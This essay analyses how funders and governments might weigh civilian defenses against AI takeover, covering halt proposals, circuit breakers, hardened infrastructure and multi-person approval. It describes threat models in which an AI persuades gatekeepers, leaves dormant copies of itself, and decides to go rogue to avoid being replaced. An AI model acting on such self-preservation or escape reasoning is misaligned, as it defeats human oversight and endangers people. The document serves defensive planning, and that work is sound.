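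Forecasters can also overdo the compounding. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign might fail and gave him a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. Yudkowsky criticized this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he says that the main error is to multiply absolute probabilities, when the probability of each stage should assume that the earlier ones have gone well.

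The defensive planner's three assumptions are hardly independent. A slow attempt gives governments time to organize, and the slow progress that makes such an attempt likely also keeps rival AI systems close behind the leader. If the first assumption has a 30 percent chance, the second a 60 percent chance given the first, and the third a 70 percent chance given both, all three hold 12.6 percent of the time. That is nearly five times the figure for independent assumptions. The critics are right that planners should count their assumptions, but multiplying the probabilities as though the assumptions were independent can make a reasonable plan look absurd.

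### A planning exercise with a puzzle game

A formula that includes every probability is only as good as the estimates people put into it. Someone who wants a plan to work may unknowingly raise their estimate of the probability of whatever the plan requires. Raymond Arnold thought he saw this happen while trying out a workshop on planning.

Arnold used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the rules of each level are blocks of words that the player can push. People normally solve it by experimenting. He told his participants to study a level without touching anything, write down a complete plan with a probability for each step, and try to get it right the first time. If they didn't know how part of the level worked, they were to make two or three guesses.

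Three fairly young alignment researchers did the exercise, each alone with Arnold. Two were new to the game and finished the first couple of levels easily before reaching a harder one. The third had played before and resumed from about where he had left off. Each concluded that the hard level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They said they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely, but they gave it a probability of about 70 percent. When it proved false, they chose a different assumption, gave that one about 70 percent too, and failed again. The same thing happened a third time, so all nine predictions were wrong. One participant lowered his estimate to 60 percent along the way.

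If the estimates had been accurate and the attempts independent, the probability of nine failures in a row would have been less than 1 in 30,000. But the attempts were related, since a person who misunderstands a level tends to keep failing at it. If each participant counts as a single trial, the probability of three failures is 2.7 percent. That is decent evidence that these three people were overconfident, but it doesn't tell us much about anyone else.

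Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group and got similar results. He later tried it on a mixed group that included more experienced people, several of them rather pessimistic about AI, and they seem to have done better. One solved the level on the first attempt. Another failed but had predicted that they would. A third gave about even odds on each of three attempts, and had expected to be surprised but was still shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were.

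There was no comparison group, and no outsider rated the same assumptions without having a plan that depended on them. Puzzle game designers also try to mislead players, which the physical world doesn't do. One commenter on Arnold's account pointed out that the participants' reasoning was partly sound, because they knew that the level had a solution. If a solvable level can't be solved unless some assumption is true, then the assumption is true. The participants were wrong to think that they had ruled out everything else. People who reason this way about AI may be making that mistake and also wrongly assuming that a solution exists, since nobody has promised them one. Another commenter suggested mixing in some impossible levels to make a better test.

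A different critic thought that the anecdotes could equally be a reason to distrust arguments for doom, which also involve abstract reasoning about an unfamiliar subject. The reply was that the participants' errors were biased toward whatever their plans needed to be true. If that pattern is real, it should lower confidence in plans more than in predictions generally.

The size of such a bias matters for the choice between measures A and B, because A is the better choice as long as a contestable attempt is more than 10.6 percent likely. A planner who would have said 10 percent when first asked, but drifted up to 25 percent after spending a year on grid transformers, would choose the wrong measure. That drift is small compared with the gap between the puzzle players' 70 percent and their record of no successes in nine attempts. A simple precaution is to get the estimate from someone with no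 stake in any of the defenses, before anyone has drawn up a list of measures.

### Outs that nobody has noticed

Some commenters on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* went beyond arguing that nobody can count humanity's outs. One pointed out that a losing player's outs may include the next few turns simply going better than feared. A player who stakes everything on a single card throws that chance away, and would do better with ordinary sound play. Another commenter imagined a hundred people each playing to a different out and getting in one another's way.

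These comments favor general readiness over bets on specific rescues. In a discussion published in 2021, Yudkowsky similarly recommended preparing for a miracle without knowing which one. His example was assembling a team of trusted people who could run large AI projects confidentially, because a lucky break in alignment would plausibly be useless without such a team.

The same reasoning can change the ranking of civilian defenses. Suppose that 10 of the 25 percentage points that the three-scenario example assigns to contestable attempts belong to kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Spare transformers raise the chance of survival by 8 points against the foreseen attacks but don't help against the others, so they add 1.2 points overall. A broader measure, such as food reserves together with trained emergency staff, might add only 5 points against each kind of attack, but because it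 helps against all of them, it adds 1.25 points overall, slightly more than the transformers. A planner who treated all 25 points as foreseen attacks would have scored the transformers at 2.0 and ranked them well ahead.

This is a good argument for breadth, but not for working on the most likely failure. Both measures in the calculation work only in contestable attempts, and a planner preparing for a fast takeover would know just as little about the outs there. Ladish replied that outs are hard to find whatever people call the search. He expected that in most worlds where humanity wins, some people would have worked out what could save it and acted on that. Yudkowsky expected the decisive break to come as a surprise. Anyone who agrees with Ladish should put more money into specific defenses, and anyone who sides with Yudkowsky should put more into people and institutions that can respond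 to almost anything.

The commenters also worried that drastic plans would do damage, because a plan that does enormous harm is much easier to think of than one that solves the problem. Even a few people who decide that their drastic plan is the only way out could undo the good done by many careful people. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern, but he took some comfort in how badly people drawn to rash and destructive plans tend to carry them out. He mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995.

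The formula treats harm as a negative effect, but a planner can enter only the harm they foresee. That should count more against defenses that could go badly wrong in many ways than against defenses like clean indoor air and stored food, which have few. For example, the wrong people, or an AI that has taken control of the switch, could use a government's emergency power to cut off electricity or communications.

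### When "zero effect" is a guess

Planners who ignore fast takeovers assume that civilian defenses would have no effect during them. Nobody has tested such defenses against an AI far beyond human ability, so this assumption is a judgment that probably deserves some doubt. In a scenario with a probability of 60 percent, even a small chance that the defenses would work can add a lot to their expected benefit.

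In the original example, measure B added 1 point of survival in both fast and contestable attempts and was worth 0.85 points overall. Suppose the planner now thinks there is a one in five chance that B adds 15 points in a fast takeover, and that otherwise it adds nothing. The expected gain in that scenario is 3 points, which comes to 1.8 when multiplied by the scenario's 60 percent probability. The contestable case contributes the same 0.25 as before, so B is now worth 2.05 points, slightly more than A's 2.0. The planner should choose B, even though most of its expected value comes from fast takeovers, where it has a four in five chance of adding nothing.

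The calculation correctly applies the planner's own formula. It shows that carelessly estimating a benefit as zero can misdirect money, which is a fault in the estimate and not in the method. But the result is fragile. If the chance were one in six instead of one in five, B would be worth 1.75 points and would lose to A. Fifteen points is also a large gain for a civilian measure, since it would raise survival in a fast takeover from 2 to 17 percent. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of plans that look 40 percent likely on paper should hesitate to give a one in five chance to a defense against a superhuman attacker. The planner would also have to be equally generous to A. If there were a 5 percent chance that spare transformers added 10 points in a fast takeover, A would be worth 2.3 points and would lead again.

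The objection is stronger as an argument for research. If a study could establish in advance whether B works in a fast takeover, the answer would be yes one time in five, and the planner would choose B, then worth 9.25 points (0.6 × 15 + 0.25). The other four times, the planner would choose A, worth 2.0 points. The average is 3.45 points, compared with 2.05 for the better measure chosen without the study. The study is therefore worth 1.4 points, more than B was worth in the original example. No real study could be so conclusive, because there is no attacker of the right kind to test against, but one that was right only some of the time could still be worth funding. A planner who is already certain that B would fail in a fast takeover has no reason to commission one.

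### When every planner makes the same choice

Planners who each reason correctly might still allocate money badly as a group. Suppose ten funders have a million dollars each, and each asks where the next million would do the most good. They all choose contestable attempts, so nobody prepares for the likeliest case. Critics find this result hard to accept, and they have a reason to, because returns diminish. The tenth million spent on contestable attempts does less good than the first, so by then some of the money should be going elsewhere.

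We can estimate the loss by assuming, as before, that each doubling of spending adds 8 points to the chance of surviving a contestable attempt and 1 point to the chance of surviving a fast takeover. Suppose each scenario already has $1 million worth of defenses, and the funders have another $10 million to spend.

| How the ten million is divided | Contestable attempts | Fast takeover | Overall gain in survival |
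|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks contestable attempts | $10.0 million | $0 | 6.9 points |
| Best division | $8.2 million | $1.8 million | 7.3 points |
| In proportion to likelihood | $2.9 million | $7.1 million | 5.8 points |
| Everyone picks the fast takeover | $0 | $10.0 million | 2.1 points |

The stampede loses about 0.4 points, which is enough to be worth avoiding. The funders could avoid it by telling one another what they are buying, or by each dividing their own million in the best proportions. But the stampede still does better than dividing the money by likelihood, and far better than a stampede in the other direction. These results depend on defenses being eight times as effective in contestable attempts.

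But this calculation leaves out the harm done by neglect. When nobody studies the most likely case, nobody discovers that a supposedly useless defense works, and nobody has the skills to take advantage of a lucky break. Bensinger believed alignment research had already reached that point, with nearly everyone working full time on assumptions he considered unrealistic. He gave no count to support this impression, but people who knew the work well, including Yudkowsky, shared it.

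Which case is likeliest is less clear than the objection implies. Bensinger surveyed MIRI's researchers in about 2021, and the five who replied put the chance of failure at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. He cautioned that so few answers might not represent the staff. Even so, they vary widely for an organization that outsiders often treat as having a single view. Someone who answers 66 percent gives humanity about a one in three chance, and presumably thinks much is still undecided.

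The main reply to the critics is that prevention already addresses the likeliest failure, regardless of the civilian defense budget, and most of the critics' own effort goes into prevention.

### A halt instead of better defenses

By January 2024, MIRI had lost most of its hope that alignment research would succeed in time. It moved its main effort to policy and public communication, to seek an international agreement to stop progress toward AI smarter than humans. MIRI called this plan very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other it knew of.

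*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team rather than the whole institute, describes what the plan would require. Its central proposal is a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI. The Halt could last for decades, until researchers had solved the technical problems of making such systems safe, including some that nobody has identified yet. Governments don't currently want a Halt, so the immediate request is for an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and equipment that would let them impose one if they changed their minds.

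Much of the Off Switch depends on computer chips. Training a leading AI system takes many thousands of specialized chips, which governments could count, monitor and restrict. Governments would also need to prevent the theft of finished models and training secrets. Barnett and Scher describe governments first dealing with any urgent threat, such as an AI system already out of control, then pausing development briefly, and then settling into the long moratorium. They largely leave open what should come after that. They admit that a Halt would be hard to achieve and isn't a complete strategy. They also admit that a government could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, though they think careful design and shared international enforcement could reduce that risk.

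Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon. A Halt appeals to someone worried about the most likely failure because it would take effect before the dangerous system existed, so it wouldn't matter how fast that system could have moved or how far it would have outclassed the people defending against it.

Barnett and Scher are much less hopeful about defensive acceleration, which they say "may be hopeless". They consider a world in which powerful AI has spread to many people, including terrorists. Threats of retaliation don't deter an attacker who is willing to die, so society would have to block every kind of attack. It would need working defenses in every important field at once, and would have to build them fast enough to keep pace with new weapons. They expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to be much easier to make than to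 stop.

It is very hard for defenders to succeed everywhere, because the compounding of assumptions discussed earlier works against them here. If there were five important fields and defenders had an 80 percent chance of keeping up in each, independently of the others, they would have only a 33 percent chance of keeping up in all five.

This argument is strong against relying on defense alone but weaker against adopting a particular defense. A planner who uses the formula doesn't need defense to be sufficient and needs to know only how much the next measure adds. Barnett and Scher accept that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks in practice. They suggest that controls on dangerous supplies could make it more workable, and that monitoring orders for synthetic DNA could reduce some biological risks at small cost. In their list of research questions, they ask which defensive technologies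 matter most and tell the reader to build them.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from different goals. Barnett and Scher want to prevent large catastrophes, even those short of extinction, so one successful biological attack would count as a failure of defense. For a planner who cares only about whether humans keep control of their future, a terrible epidemic is survivable if it leaves governments standing. The same vaccine program can therefore look inadequate by the first standard and valuable by the second.

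In an appendix on points of disagreement, Barnett and Scher explain why they concentrate on a Halt. They weigh how likely each scenario is and how much they think work in that scenario would reduce the risk, the rule that critics of contestable planning distrust. They also list what must be true for a Halt to be worth pursuing, beginning with the premises that it is politically possible for enough countries to agree to a long one and technically possible for them to enforce it. A year earlier, MIRI itself had called success by this route very unlikely. A defender of spare transformers could fairly ask whether worldwide agreement is also improbable but more comfortable to work on. To answer, Barnett and Scher would have to estimate how much their work could raise the chance of agreement.

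## The case for turning hopeless scenarios into contestable ones

A worldwide halt would change which scenario people face, since a system that hasn't been built can't attempt a fast takeover. Some researchers think civilian defenses could change the scenario too. They accept that humanity would lose to certain attempts today, but they attribute this partly to how people have built the world. For example, robots obey whoever controls their software, and operators run much of the power supply through computers that an intruder could also use. On this view, planners who write off fast takeovers and critics who want to work on the most likely failure both mistakenly treat the list of hopeless scenarios as fixed. They argue about how much attention those scenarios deserve, although defenders could reduce their number.

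In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but, "given our countermeasures", can't yet disempower humanity. By this definition, better countermeasures would keep more capable systems inside the sweet spot. Carlsmith doubts that people can count on benefiting from the sweet spot, especially for long. Buterin also regards an AI's advantage over people as something society can adjust.

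### The missing term

The formula for weighting by difference made multiplies each scenario's probability by the change a measure makes to survival there. It leaves out changes in the probabilities themselves. With those included, it becomes

*V*(*m*) = Σ [*p*(*s*) × Δ(*m*, *s*) + *c*(*s*) × δ(*m*, *s*)]

where *c*(*s*) is the current chance of survival in scenario *s*, and δ(*m*, *s*) is the number of percentage points by which the measure changes that scenario's probability. The δ values add up to zero, since any probability that leaves one scenario has to go to another.

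In the three-scenario example, people survive 2 percent of fast takeovers and 50 percent of contestable attempts. Suppose a hardening program moves 5 points of probability from fast takeovers to contestable attempts. Overall survival rises by 5 × (0.50 − 0.02) = 2.4 points, which is more than the 2.0 points from measure A, the spare transformers. The program would match A if it moved about 4.2 points, or 7 percent of all fast takeovers.

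The program and the transformers also help each other. Together they add 4.8 points rather than 4.4, because the transformers are now useful in 30 percent of cases instead of 25. (The extra 0.4 comes from multiplying the two changes together, which the formula leaves out.)

The 2.4-point gain depends on people surviving the newly contestable attempts as often as the old ones. That assumption is generous, because an attempt that has only just stopped being hopeless is probably among the hardest to resist. The program beats measure A only if people survive more than 42 percent of the attempts it makes contestable. If they survive 20 percent, the program is worth 0.9 points.

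A planner could get the same result without the new term. If we keep calling the moved cases "fast takeovers", the program has raised average survival in that category from 2 to 6 percent, and 4 points times a probability of 60 percent is again 2.4 points. Either description is fine, but using both would count the benefit twice. So the disagreement is about premise 5, that civilian defenses have little or no effect in a fast takeover. The definition of a fast takeover covers only *existing* defenses, but a planner can easily, and mistakenly, enter zero for the effect of defenses that nobody has built yet.

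The new term also covers prevention. Moving one percentage point of probability from a fast takeover to no attempt raises the chance of survival by 0.98 points, about twice the 0.48 points gained by moving it to a contestable attempt. A dollar spent on hardening therefore has to move about twice as much probability as a dollar spent on prevention to do the same good.

It is harder to say how far defenders could move the line. In the earlier model, the faster capability doubles, the larger the capability gap a given lead creates. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the runner-up's systems help the defenders. If defenders can hold off an attacker twice as capable as their own systems, they can cope with capability doubling every six months. If hardening lets them hold off an attacker four times as capable, they can cope with a doubling every three months. At eight times, they can cope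 with a doubling every two months, and at sixteen times, every six weeks. Each step adds a smaller range of doubling times. If capability doubled every week, the leader would be tens of millions of times as capable as the runner-up, and it's hard to believe that any amount of hardening would matter.

### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

The most developed version of this view is Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework. It builds on his division between cases where regaining control is "impossible" and cases where it is "extremely costly", and only the second kind get response plans. He divides these further into adversarial and accidental losses of control. A loss is adversarial if an AI is deliberately undermining human control. It is accidental if people have come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, or if many systems are interacting faster than anyone can follow.

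Accidental and adversarial incidents need different responses. An accidental incident usually stops once people separate the systems involved, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. If someone tampers with the breaker, it should disconnect the system by default. An adversary adapts, so he recommends responding with deliberate, escalating steps. Progressively more senior officials authorize each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

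He then sorts incidents into three classes by how drastic a response they justify. Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data center. Class 1 measures restrict networks, computing or robots more widely, and Class 2 measures shut down power and production. Measures should be used only when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage they would cause. Even a successfully contained system may have left dormant copies of itself that restart when people relax the controls, so responders have to eliminate the threat before they restore normal service.

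All of this applies to scenarios that are already contestable. For the impossible ones, Gruetzemacher relies on resilience, by which he means changes made in advance to infrastructure and institutions. The method has two steps. Planners first identify every scenario in which people could not regain control. They then look for measures that would make each one extremely costly instead, starting with the easiest. To find such measures, he suggests listing the conditions that must hold for containment to stay possible, however capable the AI is. He gives two examples:

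- Autonomous robots stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic code from equipment that humans control. The hardware enforces this, so new software can't override it.
- Every large power plant and distribution system keeps a physical shutdown that people can operate and that nobody can bypass through a computer network. Restarting it takes two people, who must both be there to prove their identity.

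Defenders could benefit from either measure without outthinking the AI, as long as they built it properly. Gruetzemacher would add rules for monitoring equipment that can make dangerous biological materials, because many accounts of a decisive AI victory rely on such technology. He counts backup food and power, which would let people survive emergency shutdowns, as a second kind of resilience.

He calls resilience more politically tractable than pausing AI and says that work could begin immediately, but his own caveats make it sound harder. A large group of experts would have to compile the complete list of conditions and probably keep revising it, and he doesn't know which organization could manage the job. Many of the measures may also do little unless most of the world adopts them. If only one country requires the robot codes, an AI can use robots made elsewhere. The same kind of coordination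 problem makes a halt difficult, though countries might agree more easily on robot codes because they wouldn't have to give up AI development.

The word "every" in the first step also matters. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states what it calls the single domain theorem, that the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. Suppose there are five such domains. Against an AI able to win in all five, the scenario becomes contestable only when defenders secure the last one. Early spending on hardening may then do less good than later spending, the opposite of the diminishing returns assumed earlier. But a less capable AI might be able to win in only two of the domains, and securing those two would then be enough. Partial hardening is therefore most useful against attackers near the line between hopeless and contestable.

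### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Much of Gruetzemacher's confidence comes from work at the research organization RAND. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose treating a superintelligent AI as security engineers treat other attackers, by specifying what it can do and designing around that. They object to the habit of treating it as all-powerful. Security engineers start with primitives, basic building blocks whose strength comes from mathematics or physics, then combine them into protocols and add practices that keep the result usable. Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for primitives in the limits on computation, information and the manipulation of physical objects, because those limits hold for any intelligence.

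They illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. Each time AIvan gains a new ability, Alice and Bob add a layer of protection. When it can find stored keys, they move the keys offline. Later they shield their equipment to keep stray signals from escaping, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Eventually AIvan can invent new physics, and they fall back on a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and that they use only once.

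Greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker break a one-time pad. Suppose the message is a single letter, and the key moves it forward through the alphabet by a random number of places from 0 to 25. AIvan intercepts the letter Q. Any of the 26 letters could have produced it, each by exactly one shift, and every shift was equally likely, so the Q gives AIvan no information about the message. Most encryption offers a weaker guarantee because it relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a much more intelligent attacker might discover how.

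Even a perfect code protects a message only in transit. AIvan could still steal the pad or persuade Bob to reveal what he read. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that layered safeguards can force an attacker to use more time, computing power or energy and make detection more likely. They don't claim that perfect defense is possible, and they want the AI and security communities to test their hypothesis. A defender who gains a few weeks and a warning from such safeguards has moved from a hopeless scenario toward a contestable one.

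### Persuading five people instead of one

If the machinery is secure, the easiest way in may be through the people who run it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion isn't assured to work, even for a superintelligent AI, and that each attempt risks exposure. The little available evidence supports this. More than a decade ago, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, but some gatekeepers refused, though they faced only a human persuader.

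Defenders can improve their odds by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. If an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading each of five people, and their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. This is less than a hundredth of its chance of persuading one person.

This result depends heavily on the approvers being independent. Suppose each person still gives way 30 percent of the time overall, but 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a cause that affects all five at once, such as a forged order from a superior they all trust. The AI then succeeds slightly more than 10 percent of the time, about forty times as often as before. Adding five more people hardly helps, because the forged order would fool them too. The approvers need to differ in ways that make it harder for one attack to work on all of them, for example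 by working for different organizations and checking orders through separate channels.

Guards can also weaken one another. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more security forces at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* warned that this could raise the risk it was meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists the three mechanisms Sagan proposed. In common-mode error, one fault defeats several safeguards together, as the forged order does. In social shirking, each guard makes less effort because others are on duty. In overcompensation, people who feel safer take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's hypotheses.

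For the five approvers, shirking seems to be a smaller problem than a shared cause of failure. If being part of a group made each person give way 50 percent of the time instead of 30, all five would still give way together only 3 percent of the time. Each would have to give way about 79 percent of the time for the group to be no better than one careful guard.

The number of targets matters too. Suppose there are a thousand teams of five, any one of which could do catastrophic harm. If an AI approaches them all at once, with a 0.24 percent chance of persuading each whole team, it has a 91 percent chance of persuading at least one. But suppose it approaches them one after another, half of the people who refuse report it, and a single report ends the campaign. Its chance of success is then below 0.3 percent, however many teams there are. Multi-person approval is therefore a strong defense against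 an AI that has to proceed step by step, but a weak one if the AI can act everywhere before the first warning reaches anyone.

### Barten's objections

In a commentary on the RAND paper, Otto Barten agrees that requiring several people to act together is its strongest idea, but he is unsure whether this can make an AI's chance of success vanishingly small. He is much more critical of the technical safeguards, because some have already failed against human attackers. The computer worm Stuxnet reached machines that their operators had kept off outside networks. Shielded rooms and cryptography fail if someone manipulates the people who use them, and limits on how much data can leave a system may not help if the AI needs to send only a little. Barten thinks the RAND paper is clearly wrong to suggest that many existing safeguards against people might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI.

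Stuxnet shows that isolation can fail, but not that it is useless. Vermeer and Heitzenrater could reply that a barrier is worth having if it makes an attack slower and easier to notice. That is less comforting when one successful, undetected attack is enough for a takeover.

Barten also objects that hardening takes too long. The RAND approach involves thoroughly checking and rechecking security, which could take years, and he thinks that is much too slow for a fast or even a medium takeoff. Military experience supports him. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. The Navy began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Civilian projects may move faster, but a hardening program with only a 40 percent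 chance of being ready in time is worth 0.96 points, not 2.4. The spare transformers would need a similar discount, since they can also take years to build.

His most fundamental objection is that new science may make the defenses irrelevant. He compares the problem to medieval knights preparing for an enemy with nuclear weapons, who would gain nothing by restricting access to horses and swords. An AI that invents a new class of weapon wouldn't need to break anyone's encryption. The one-time pad survives new physics because its guarantee is purely mathematical, but it protects only messages, and there is no equivalent guarantee for cities, crops or lungs.

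The number of things to protect is another difficulty. Barten imagines an AI that kills 1 percent of the world's population to show its power and then threatens the rest. To rule that out, governments would have to secure existing weapons, food, water, nuclear plants and much else, and many leaders still doubt that AI poses an existential risk.

Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, similarly expects that reliably hardening the world against superintelligence would itself take superhuman help, because people can't block a strategy they could neither think of nor recognize. Some of that help might come from weaker AI systems that people have good reason to trust, but relying on systems that might side with the attacker would be extremely risky. He considers hardening most promising against earlier systems that aren't yet superintelligent, which again puts most of the benefit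 near the line.

Barten still wants people to try defenses that stop an attack at the point of harm, because they work regardless of who built the AI or what they wanted. They would help against an AI with its own goals, a rogue state, or a company trying to seize power with an obedient system. An aligned AI is safe only as long as nobody removes its alignment, which a careless or malicious person with a copy of an open model could do. He doesn't think a fast takeoff is certain, and he doubts that anyone can show in advance that hardening would fail against every kind of attacker. He says he would become much less pessimistic if serious researchers and policymakers committed to giving fewer people access to the most dangerous weapons and infrastructure controls, and lengthened the chain of people an AI would have to persuade.

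### Whether readiness deters

Gruetzemacher claims that resilience can also deter an attack, because an AI that sees how well people have prepared may decide not to attempt one. Hardened infrastructure makes a takeover harder to plan, and a credible threat of containment makes it more likely to fail. The threat is credible only if leaders would carry it out, so the food reserves that make a shutdown easier to order could contribute to deterrence even if they are never used.

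Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work on a rogue AI. Deterrence requires an opponent that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to have those incentives, and that sanctions, legal liability and perhaps even force may not influence it.

Their objection applies more to threats of punishment than to defenses that make an attack likely to fail. An AI that doesn't fear retaliation may still have no reason to try a plan that won't work. In Carlsmith's description, an AI compares its best option for going rogue with its best option for not doing so. He argues that making success harder can affect that choice even if some routes stay open.

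Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued obedience at 40. It attacks if its chance of success is above 40 percent, so defenses that reduce this chance from 70 to 30 percent would deter it. But if the AI learns that its developers will replace it next month, it might value obedience at only 5, and it would attack even with a 30 percent chance. Gruetzemacher concedes that systems in this position may take large risks. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, says that such a model might have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". The defenses would then fail to deter the AI, but they would still reduce its chance of winning from 70 to 30 percent.

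Deterrence also requires the AI to know about the defenses, which conflicts with keeping them secret. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on public discussions of how to detect and stop malicious AI, and compare this to handing an enemy the war plans. A partial solution would be to publicize that safeguards exist while hiding how they work and where they are. This would fit Gruetzemacher's argument, because he wants the AI to be uncertain about its chances.

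A half-built defense could provoke an attack, because an AI that expects its chances to get worse has a reason to act now. Whether that would be bad for people depends on what the AI would otherwise have done. If it would have waited until it was unbeatable, an early attack moves probability from a fast takeover to a contestable attempt, and each percentage point moved raises the chance of survival by 0.48 points. If it would never have attacked, each percentage point moved to a contestable attempt lowers the chance of survival by 0.50 points.

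## Whether civilian defenses would fail against a fast takeover

Premise 5 of the argument for weighting by difference made is that civilian defenses add little or nothing to the chance of surviving a fast takeover. If that is true, an AI that concluded before attacking that no defense could stop it would be right. The fullest public debate about this premise began in July 2025, when Buterin criticized a widely read story about an AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the story, replied almost line by line, and other researchers joined in.

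### Two and a half years before the attack

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a story with two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds signs that its best AI is working against it, but keeps using the AI because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The AI designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to it. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to the government and then runs a booming robot economy. In 2029, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart make a deal at humanity's expense, and a joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces them. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 silently infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

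In the story, humans last have a plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, two and a half years before the attack that kills them within hours. If takeover means lasting control, it is complete well before the attack, so a defense against the diseases could save billions of lives without giving people back any say in what happens next.

### Buterin's three cases

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) set aside when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default. He objected that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly unchanged, even though it includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's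 buildings. He then examined the three main ways the leading AI might win.

He listed protections against disease that engineers and biologists are already developing. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps clean the air. With automatic tests, people can learn within hours that they are infected, and sensors detect viruses that nobody has seen before. Some treatments strengthen the immune system in general. He guessed that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, early warning and quarantine 3-fold, and even a crude boost to immunity 1.5-fold. He estimated that together they would cut transmission perhaps 10- to 20-fold, enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

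The three factors multiply to 18. An outbreak grows if each case infects more than one other person and shrinks if it infects fewer, so whether 18 is enough depends on how many people one case infects when nobody is immune. For measles, that number is typically 12 to 18, according to *Guarding the gatekeepers*, a review of hospital outbreaks.

| People infected by each case | After a 10-fold cut | After an 18-fold cut | After a 20-fold cut |
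|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

So the 18-fold cut brings measles to the threshold or below it, while a 10-fold cut, the low end of Buterin's range, lets it keep spreading. The bottom row matters too, because the usual range for measles is uncertain. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* fitted a transmission model to 172 immunity studies in 57 countries. Fewer than 13 percent of the studies gave a median between 12 and 18, and the estimates ran from 0.93 to 147.

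Buterin's factors also depend on almost everyone having the protections. Suppose the measures cut transmission 18-fold where people use them and do nothing elsewhere. To stop a disease with 12 infections per case, they would have to cover about 97 percent of the contacts through which it spreads, compared with 71 percent for a disease with 3 infections per case. The quarantine factor is the most doubtful against an attack like the one in the story, because people who feel well will isolate only if a test detects what they are carrying. Without that factor, the measures cut transmission 6-fold, and each measles case still infects two or three people.

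Reducing a disease's transmission can delay its spread considerably, even if it doesn't stop it. Suppose an outbreak begins with 1,000 cases, each of which infects 15 others. Ignoring immunity, there are a billion new cases after about five rounds of infection. If transmission is cut 10-fold, so that each case infects 1.5 others on average, reaching that number takes about 34 rounds. If a round lasts 12 days, roughly the figure for measles, defenders have more than a year instead of two months. The attacker could trigger the disease early, but would then miss most of the targets.

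Buterin was just as hopeful about software, though he admitted that most experts are not. His data are thin, consisting of a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code that an AI research tool compiled for him. His better argument is that developers can search a program for flaws before releasing it, so if excellent bug-finding AI is openly available, attackers should find few. He expected bugs to persist where the programmer's intentions are hard to define or where nobody cares much about security, but not in the systems that keep people alive. In the story, the leading AI has 100 million copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they couldn't produce secure code, he wrote, superintelligence must be much weaker than it is in the story.

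That is a good answer to anyone who thinks secure software is impossible, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls all those copies. Buterin expected that an attacker with sole access to such a bug finder would find plenty of flaws in the short term. Power stations also run on code released years ago, and their owners would have to repair it while the attacker searched it for flaws.

To counter AI persuasion, he recommended a less centralized internet and personal AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. With such an assistant, a person facing a superhuman persuader would have an almost equally capable analyst on their side. Taiwan already has an app that runs on the user's phone and checks messages for scams and rumors. Getting everyone to use a personal assistant within a few years would be very hard, but he thought it might be enough to equip the politicians,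 officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

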